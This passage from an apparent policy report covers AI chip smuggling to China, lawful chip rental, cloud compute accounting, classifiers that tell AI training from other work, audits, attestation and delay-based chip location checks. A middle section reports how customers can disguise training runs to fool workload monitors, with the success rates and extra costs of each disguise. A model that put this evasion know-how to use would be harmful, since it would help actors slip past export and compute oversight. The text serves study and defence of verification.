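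Some rentals took place in the US itself. Gardizy reports in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that the US barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to customers in China but let Chinese firms buy or rent the same chips for use on American soil. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the companies that did so. ByteDance is also DayOne's largest customer, according to Faisal, though much of that capacity may serve its ordinary apps.

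Lawful renting may well have given Chinese companies as much computing as smuggling did. King's lowest estimate of what they rent is almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate of what was smuggled into China. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that even perfect customs enforcement would have prevented only about half of this access. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

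### How many chips did smugglers take to China?

Nobody has counted smuggled chips, and published estimates vary enormously because researchers infer them from different evidence. The Financial Times estimated that smugglers took $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in April 2025. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. This method can reveal sales that never appear in customs data, including sales of Nvidia's top-tier B200. But a contract doesn't prove delivery, and a server that passes through two middlemen may appear in two contracts. Reporters also miss dealers who don't share their documents. Multiplying the figure by four would give an unreliable annual total, because the period began with a sudden restriction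 on the H20, a chip popular in China, which gave buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers.

C4ADS counted individual shipments and got a far smaller number. It identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight GPUs. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, bundled into larger contracts. These counts are good evidence that particular chips moved, but they are best read as a minimum because they probably miss most shipments whose papers describe the goods as something else.

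Epoch AI tries to include undocumented smuggling in its estimate, and the known cases fall well short of its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The $1 billion reported by the Financial Times would be about 30,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's average price, and the Supermicro case adds 74,000. Even if every GPU that Megaspeed imported had gone to China, which nobody has shown, the total would be about 240,000. The comparison is rough, since a newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent and smugglers charge more than list price. Still, either most of the smuggling remains undiscovered or Epoch AI's median is too high, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

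### Who noticed, and how late

US officials first inspected Megaspeed within about three months of the first large shipments, but the Entity List entry took another 26 months. Weak evidence may explain part of the delay, since in October 2025 officials still had no conclusive proof that chips had gone to China. But the listing required only a significant risk, and officials already had reason to suspect one in 2024.

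Politics probably contributed to the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. BIS had added no company to the list since October 2025, and the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even the Treasury secretary complained publicly that Megaspeed wasn't on the list.

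Journalists and researchers found several of the other cases, often by buying trade data or talking to insiders. They were sometimes faster than governments. The hard drive story came out within three months, but some of the shipments C4ADS traced were more than two and a half years old when it published. None of the public accounts describes a case being first detected through a cloud provider's usage records. Investigators started from purchases, shipments, documents and visits, most of which concern the chip rather than its user.

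The known cases are a biased sample. Megaspeed attracted attention because it bought so much so fast, and a hundred small buyers who together bought as much might not have. Malaysian import records were available from a commercial data service, so a similar company would have been harder to investigate in a country that keeps those records secret. Remote rental is probably the most under-represented kind of case, because police have no crime to investigate when a rental is lawful.

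Enforcement priorities also affect which cases become public. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that six of the year's first seven US export enforcement actions arose from Entity List violations. A middleman that BIS hasn't listed is less likely to appear in such a case, and procurement networks keep switching to new middlemen. The documented cases may also include people who did nothing wrong. The defendants in the Supermicro and Houston cases deny the charges, and the missing chips could still turn up in Megaspeed's inventory.

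## What can a cloud provider see of its customers' work?

Cloud providers keep a lot of usage records, although none of the documented cases is known to have come to light through them. Providers need this data to bill customers, keep machines from overheating and find out why a job has slowed down, none of which requires reading a customer's program or files.

### What the provider records

A cloud provider collects identity and payment details from its customers, although they can fake many of them. For billing, it records which chips a customer booked and for how many hours. For maintenance, it measures how much power the machines draw and how much traffic passes between them. According to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers, some also record how busy each accelerator and its memory are. Providers don't normally collect the customer's code, its training data or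 the settings of a training run.

The switches that connect a provider's servers can log when each transfer began, how long it lasted, how much data it carried and which machines were at either end, without storing the data itself. These records can help reveal large training runs, which produce heavy, regular traffic between servers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, points out that this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, so the provider can see it but someone monitoring internet cables can't. The switches don't capture traffic between chips inside a single server. Those links carry terabytes per second, compared with around 100 gigabytes per second between servers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that tapping them would be very difficult.

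What else the provider can see depends on what it rents out. A customer who rents a bare machine gets the whole physical server and chooses its software, so the provider has to rely on the meters and switches outside the server.

When customers rent virtual machines, the provider's software divides up the server and can measure how much processor time, memory and network capacity each customer uses. The GPU is often an exception, because the provider hands it over to the customer's virtual machine. In *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the readings of how busy a GPU is come from a monitoring program and an Nvidia driver that run inside the customer's virtual machine. The readings are sent only if the customer installs the monitoring program.

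With a managed service, the provider's own software starts the job. On the training platform that *L4* (2025) describes, the provider assigns the machines, sets up the software and loads the customer's data and model before training begins. One of AWS's managed services can also report each GPU's utilisation, memory, health and temperature, according to the company's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026).

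A managed provider could in principle read much of what its software handles, but providers' terms of service generally rule this out unless the customer agrees, the cluster's health requires it or the law compels it.

### How to count a customer's calculations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has used. The basic formula is:

Total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

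Peak speed is the most operations per second the chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 48,000 H100s running for 60 days. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $190 million.

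The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and the chip maker publishes the peak speed. Egan and Heim conclude that providers can easily convert the chip-hours they already bill for into total operations. The European Commission's guidelines let AI developers estimate training compute in a similar way, by tracking GPU usage, or by working out the number of operations from the model's design, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A common rule of thumb for the design-based method is six operations per model parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, two to process the text and four to calculate how to adjust the model. A provider can't normally use this method because it doesn't know the size of the model or of the training data.

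Utilisation is harder for the provider to measure. Nvidia's standard "GPU utilisation" reading is the share of time the chip is doing anything at all, so it can be 100% while the chip performs 40% of its possible arithmetic. Without a better measurement, the provider can assume 100% and get an upper limit on the computation done, which in this example is two and a half times the true figure.

Peak speed also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the older A100's peak speed as 19.5 trillion operations per second in one common format and 624 trillion in another. Heim and colleagues' own example of a 10^26-operation run uses 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which is 130 million GPU-hours, nearly double the figure above. Lower utilisation explains only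 part of the gap, and the rest implies a slower peak speed.

A cloud provider can easily use billing records to tell a run of 10^26 FLOP from one of 10^24, but not to determine whether a customer is just above or below a legal threshold.

Power readings don't solve this problem. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much hidden computing an inspector could rule out with a perfect power meter and no trust in the operator. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same power trace fits many different amounts of work. Based on their measurements of A100s, the inspector could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The upper limit fell from 116% to 5.9% under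 the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

### The same job at ten providers

Suppose the customer divides the 10^26 run equally among ten providers. What each provider sees depends on whether the customer uses them all at the same time or one after another.

| What each provider sees | Whole job at one provider | One tenth, all at the same time | One tenth, one after another |
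|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 48,000 | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| Days | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| GPU-hours | 69 million | 6.9 million | 6.9 million |
| Total FLOP | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Bill | $190 million | $19 million | $19 million |

If a rule counts only total FLOP, each provider sees a tenth of the threshold in both cases. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also record the rate of computing. A customer who moves from one provider to the next still needs 48,000 chips at a time, and very few customers need that many.

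Recording the rate doesn't help when all ten providers work at the same time. A booking of 4,800 H100s for two months is large, but it is less than 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and many ordinary AI companies could need that much. The remaining clue is that the ten parts have to exchange results over outside networks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers could look for this in the volume and destinations of a customer's traffic, but says it would probably be hard unless they share information. Training methods that need less communication are also weakening this clue. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised its parts only once every 38 minutes.

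Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that customers would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough chips. They assumed a threshold slightly above the size of existing models. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to split the work among more than ten providers to keep every part below the threshold. A job that only slightly exceeds the threshold could be split between two providers.

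### Can a provider tell training from other work?

Heim and colleagues argue that, besides measuring the size of a job, providers can probably use data they mostly already collect to tell what type of job it is, such as training a large model or running one for users.

In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating the model. Heim and colleagues expected the largest runs to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the outside. Running a finished model, or inference, usually takes far fewer linked chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts each group at dozens to the low hundreds of chips.

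Training and inference also differ in their power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, because the chips drew peak power at the same time, while inference left about 21%.

When Heim and colleagues made the claim, the best evidence came from classifiers (programs that sort jobs into types) that were about 95% accurate on recorded data. They cautioned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Several teams have since run more demanding tests.

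*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used network records from a large training platform to identify customers' training jobs, with help from engineers at Huawei Cloud. The platform's operators knew which machines each customer had rented but not how many jobs were running on them. The software groups chips that send each other data, then merges groups that occupy the same servers, because the records don't include traffic inside a server. From one minute of records, it found 19 separate training jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the customers confirmed the result. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it also identified with 100% accuracy how the customer had divided the work among the chips.

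This is the best evidence that a provider can learn a lot from the outside, because a real platform has used the software since October 2024. But the software is designed to diagnose slow training jobs. It separates training jobs from one another on a platform where training is the normal activity, and the customers in the test weren't trying to hide anything.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a GPU's built-in readings can distinguish AI training from other work. They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The jobs included AI training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It was also at least 99%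 accurate on undisguised jobs on a GPU model it had not been trained on.

Even a 3% false alarm rate can make most alarms false when training is rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training, the classifier would correctly flag 99 of them, along with about 300 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. This calculation treats each job as a single test, but the published rates are for 30-second samples, and a provider could watch for longer. Providers can reduce false alarms by checking only customers with very large bookings, as Heim and colleagues propose, or by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Either choice protects small customers, whose jobs account for most of the potential false alarms.

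Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the software that reports the built-in readings. That is true of a managed service, but on an AWS virtual machine the driver runs inside the customer's system, and on a bare-metal machine the customer controls all the software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that anyone who controls the software could forge the readings or replay old ones.

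Researchers measured the electric current to a single H200 chip with an external probe. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. A provider can attach such a probe without the customer's help. But nobody has shown that the method works on other types of chip, and a large data centre would need many probes.

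A meter for the whole building would be far cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training, roughly one cycle per second, in a facility's total power draw. Using five-minute samples, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. However, the data were simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm also triggered the detector.

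### What happens when customers hide their work?

A customer can deliberately run a job so that its measurements resemble those of permitted work. Every team that tested this found that it sometimes works, usually at a considerable cost.

Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, which the attacker designed with access to an earlier classifier's inner workings. It returned to 100% after they trained the classifier on examples of the same disguise. On servers with several GPUs, which are more relevant to large models, their classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training even without training on that disguise.

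Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99% of training under three of their four disguises. Under the fourth, they caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at the moment when the model updates. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In the simulated data centre, the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter detected at least 87% of those runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing a model needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%. If the $190 million run above needed that much more computing, it would cost roughly $180 million to $510 million more. A company competing on price couldn't easily absorb the extra cost, but a government might be willing to pay it.

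*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a chip is doing the work its customer declared. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does the declared work, and the monitor then raises an alarm at anything different. The monitor needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it, so a new disguise gives the customer less of an advantage. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including under five disguises it had never encountered. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

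These results depend on a good initial recording. If the inspector leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor can raise alarms constantly. If the recording includes undeclared training, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm when it should, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with known training. The experiment used one GPU and one very small model, with 168 million parameters. A cloud customer whose work changes every day would have to declare and record far more.

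None of these tests combined a real data centre, thousands of chips and a customer trying to hide its work. Jiang and colleagues worked at that scale, but without a customer hiding anything. The tests that included concealment used at most eight GPUs or a simulation. The evidence supports Heim and colleagues' claim for large, ordinary training runs, and is encouraging but incomplete for disguised ones.

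Confidential computing hides the customer's program and data from the provider, but the provider still knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can still measure power and traffic from outside the server. The provider may lose some readings from inside the chip, and it can no longer inspect the program when a measurement looks odd.

### What if training and inference look alike?

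Modern methods blur the distinction between training and inference, which makes telling them apart less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. Developers also use inference for training when they have one model write practice material for another.

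According to PPC Land, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate such synthetic data towards a model's training compute. A classifier could therefore correctly label that work as inference and still give a regulator the wrong total. The opposite error is also possible. Kimpson's monitor flagged a job that ran every step of training but discarded every update, so no model improved.

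A provider can label a job correctly and count its computing accurately without knowing what the work is for. A run of 10^26 FLOP could produce a general chatbot or a model that predicts the weather, and the chips would go through much the same cycle in both cases. A customer who has used that much computing in total may have trained 50 modest models rather than one large one, so the total is only an upper limit on the size of any single job.

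Small jobs can be harmful too. Someone who runs an existing model to write fraudulent messages needs only a few GPUs, and to the provider that work looks like any other chatbot's. Counting calculations won't help the victims, who are better protected if the provider knows who the customer is and investigates complaints.

Heim and colleagues accept that a provider can't check details such as a model's training data without seeing confidential code or data. They suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declarations with the measurements, and following up on any mismatch. This can expose some false declarations, but a customer who truthfully declares a large training run and lies about its purpose would pass the check.

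### Objections to monitoring

Providers have practical reasons to resist monitoring their customers' work. Detailed measurement can slow a job more than any paying customer would accept. Rahman and Tajdari mention a profiling method that adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a job's running time, though their own readings and the network records that Jiang and colleagues used add almost nothing. False alarms are another risk, since a provider that suspends an innocent customer loses business and may lose a lawsuit.

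Customers may also leave for a provider that watches them less. In 2023 a US advisory committee on telecommunications security criticised a plan to verify every foreign cloud customer, partly because it could make US providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues instead propose monitoring only the few customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

The privacy objection is that measurements can reveal more than they seem to. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic" because the readings don't include a customer's data or model, but Gargiulo and Kulp list studies in which attackers used indirect signals to recover a model's structure, its internal values and, for one type of model, text that users had typed. Those attacks generally need much finer measurements than one reading per second, so a provider can protect its customers by collecting less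 detail.

Coarse records can also be revealing. Customers of the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied kept the layout of their training jobs private, and the software worked it out anyway. The engineers wanted the layout so they could repair slow jobs, which helps the customer. But a provider that also builds AI models could learn something from it about how a competitor trains.

Egan and Heim reply that providers already know how much computing each customer uses, so oversight based on this figure requires no new intrusion. That is true as long as the figure stays with the provider. A customer may accept its provider knowing the figure and still object if a government, especially a foreign one, receives it.

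Heim and colleagues suggest that aggregate, anonymous data could often be enough for governments. Totals by country and type of customer would do much to answer questions such as how much computing Chinese companies rent, for which King's estimates differ by a factor of 13. The provider wouldn't have to name anyone, though it would still need to know which customers were Chinese. Very small groups would need protection, because a total that covers only one customer reveals that customer's data.

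An investigator can't use aggregate data to find out who used particular chips on a particular day. For such cases, Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep detailed records confidential and release them only for enforcement or legal proceedings.

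## How can an outsider check a provider's account?

An auditor who obtains a provider's records still has to check whether they are true. Suppose a neocloud reports that it rents 10,000 GPUs in Johor to 40 companies, none of which faces restrictions. If the auditor asks for proof, the neocloud can produce a list of serial numbers, a customer list and a usage log. But the neocloud wrote all three, and an employee who can correct a mistake in the log can also insert a false entry.

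The auditor can compare the log with records that other companies keep. For example, 10,000 busy H100s draw about 14 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. If the landlord's meter shows 14 megawatts but the log shows only 6,000 chips in use, the log is probably missing some work. The auditor can also match invoices to bank payments and ask customers how much they rented, as accountants do when they check a company's sales. These checks can expose an invented customer or a missing one, but not a real customer fronting for someone else.

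A provider can also make its log hard to rewrite unnoticed. Each evening it calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the day's entries, and gives it to the auditor. If anyone later changes an entry, the log will no longer match the hash. The provider can share the hash without breaching confidentiality because it doesn't reveal anything about customers. However, the hash can't expose an entry that was already false when the provider calculated it.

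Customer confidentiality can keep an official from seeing a shared chip's log, and it also limits an auditor who works for just one customer. The provider can replace the other customers' names with codes, but then the auditor can't check that "customer 17" is a real company. A government inspector with a court order can see much more, so the value of an audit depends partly on whom the auditor works for.

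*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten ways to check compliance with US chip controls. Six concern where the chips are, only two concern who buys or uses them, and two concern what the chips are for.

### Visits by export officials

The US government's main tool is the end-use check, run by BIS. BIS can use a pre-licence check before the goods leave to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification after delivery to find out whether the goods are still there and being used properly.

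The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose risky shipments, and how an export control officer then visits the buyer. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate. If the result is unfavorable or unverified, the specialists should put the buyer on a watch list or refer the case to investigators.

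The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. An older article, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*, lists 11 such officers in nine locations. If there were still 11 in 2025, they averaged almost 150 checks each that year, and AI chips are only one of the many products they cover.

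Other government staff do some of the remaining checks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in a 2025 review of firearms exports that BIS had given no guidance to the trade officials who helped it. BIS therefore couldn't be confident that these officials were qualified or impartial.

The inspector general's audit covers all goods sent to China and Hong Kong, not just chips. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports for a post-shipment verification, or one in 14,600. BIS targets risky shipments, so a large order of chips is more likely to be selected than that. Of the 642 cases, 99 were still open months or years later. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of them. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but the specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. As a result, 13 cases with bad results had not led to a watch-list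 entry. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's software can't send reminders about overdue checks.

BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. It has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, nearly double its previous budget, and plans to add 290 enforcement agents, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still have too few resources, and they would give more of the work to exporters and private auditors.

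Buyers have a reason to let the officers in, because those that fail to schedule checks in time can be put on the BIS's Unverified List, which makes it harder for them to buy US goods. BIS official Kurland (2024) testified to the US Senate that the bureau added 31 parties in China to the list for this reason in 2023.

But an officer who gets in can still be deceived. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their guides' credentials, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run.

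Inspectors also need an accurate list to check against. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped to a company over the years, but these don't show what should be in a particular building today. Most data centres don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. Only members of a programme for approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

With a good list, an inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. If 5% of the neocloud's 10,000 GPUs are missing, a random sample of 60 from the list has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are missing, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. The inspector must choose the sample and make sure that staff don't bring in working chips from another hall.

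Avellar and Grunewald also discuss cheaper methods. An auditor can direct an employee who walks through the data centre with a live video camera. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. BIS could also name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy. A smuggler would struggle to get them back from China in time. BIS doesn't do this yet, and it would first need a central register of chips.

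Visits work best at declared sites. An inspector could find all 10,000 GPUs in Johor and still not know whether the neocloud has another building. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early approach relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Customers who can't inspect a data centre usually ask the provider for an accountant's report. SOC 2, the best-known type in the US, follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the provider's safeguards are well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

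If the provider requires that former employees lose access within a day, for example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and compare each person's last day with the date their account was closed. The auditor runs similar tests on door badges, backups and software changes. A Type 2 report lists the tests and any failures, so a customer learns far more from reading it than from just seeing "SOC 2" on the provider's website.

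A SOC 2 report doesn't verify who a provider's customers are. The criteria do require the provider to register and authorise users before giving them access, so the auditor may check that someone approved each new account. But an account in the name of a shell company will pass if the required paperwork is complete. The auditor has no duty to identify the company's ultimate parent or ask whether it sublets the machines.

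The provider pays the auditor and decides which of its services the audit report covers. It can also leave out its suppliers' safeguards, such as the locks and cameras at a data center where it rents space, as long as the report discloses this. A customer who wants assurance about the provider and its suppliers needs a report from each company, and the reports may cover different months. Providers usually share full reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so a journalist or member of the public is unlikely to see one.

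### European banks' right to audit the cloud

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives some customers a legal right to inspect their cloud provider. When a bank, insurer or other financial firm uses a provider for an important function, the contract must let the firm, its chosen auditor and its supervisor inspect the provider and copy relevant documents. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, such as confidentiality, the firm and the provider can agree on a different form of assurance.

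European banking guidelines from 2019 already called for similar audit rights, but a bank has trouble exercising them on its own. Few banks employ people who can audit a global cloud provider, and a provider with thousands of financial customers can't host a separate team from each. Banks therefore rely heavily on certificates and reports such as SOC 2. DORA's detailed rules allow this, but for important functions a bank can't rely on these documents alone indefinitely.

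In a pooled audit, several firms agree on a list of questions, send a joint team and split the cost. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, whose members are European banks and insurers, has audited large providers including Amazon and Google this way. The provider only has to answer each question once, and the team can include more specialists than a single bank could spare. However, the participants keep the detailed findings confidential, so the public can't tell how many faults the audits found or how quickly the providers fixed them. Pooling also suits large providers better than small ones, because a neocloud may have only one bank among its customers, which leaves that bank with no other bank to share an audit with.

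DORA also lets EU authorities supervise a provider directly if the financial system depends on it. Their first list of critical providers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data centre operator Equinix, but no company that mainly rents out GPUs. The authorities can demand documents and inspect premises. If a provider refuses to cooperate, they can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

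They can recommend that a provider fix a weakness they find, but they can't order it to. If the provider ignores the recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service.

DORA's audit rights are unusually strong, but they exist to keep financial services running when technology fails. A bank can use them to trace its own service through the provider to important subcontractors, which it has to list in a register. It can't use them to find out who else is renting the provider's chips, which is what an official tracing chip use needs to know.

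### How attestation works

All these audits involve people reading documents or looking at machines. With attestation, the chip itself supplies evidence that the operator can't easily forge. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. At the factory, the chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it calculates hashes of the low-level software it is loading.
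3. The outsider sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a short report and signs it with its secret key.
5. The outsider uses the certificate to check the signature, makes sure the random number is the one just sent, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The signature ties the answer to one particular chip, because no other chip should have the same key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first and then confirm them with attestation on powered-on chips, which would expose a replica server with a perfectly copied serial number label.

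Attestation alone doesn't show where a chip is, because a signed report sent from Johor looks the same as one sent from Shenzhen. It also requires the operator to keep the chip switched on and connected. If a chip stops sending reports, it may have been smuggled, or it may just be broken.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation works badly inside a data centre, and an operator could feed the chip a false position. Delay-based checks instead use the time a signed answer takes to come back. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and starts a timer. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

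Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km, a range that includes Johor but not China. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight fibre.

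A fast answer is much better evidence of where a chip is than a slow one. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so a chip in Johor might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can also add delay on purpose, which hides the chip's location but doesn't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a risk if the system draws smaller circles by assuming ordinary internet speeds. Some radio links and hollow fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious inspector would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 km. An attacker who takes over a landmark could also falsify the timings directly.

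Adding landmarks narrows the chip's possible location, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At Megaspeed's average price per GPU, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 400 GPUs.

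*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still rates the method as fairly imprecise. The imprecision matters most near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so if a chip answered a landmark in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds, that wouldn't prove the chip is in Vietnam.

Researchers have shown that the measurement works. A basic version has run on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud GPU that used public measurement services as landmarks. The test checked the timings against the GPU's true location and 11 decoy data centres around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine decoys, but the other two remained possible. One of the 169 landmarks that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered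 location was wrong, and the method discarded it.

This is encouraging for customers, who could use such a test to check a provider's claim about where their data is. It is weaker evidence about smuggling, because nobody in the test was trying to mislead the researchers.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that delay checks backed by physical inspections are the best available approach. CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks the debate has paid too little attention to their shortcomings. For example, they can't track a chip until someone installs and connects it, so a chip that disappears between the airport and the data centre won't respond to a check.

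### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025. It uses server data and signal delays to estimate where GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds based outside the US to use the tool so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites.

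The tool covers over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, so the requirement will have to reach many more chips to make much difference. It also applies only to non-US neoclouds, which leaves out American providers' data centres abroad.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China. Nvidia also makes its money by selling chips to the companies it will be checking. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and the reporting servers to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

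The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips, using whatever techniques are feasible when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November it was still under consideration for that bill, so it was not yet law.

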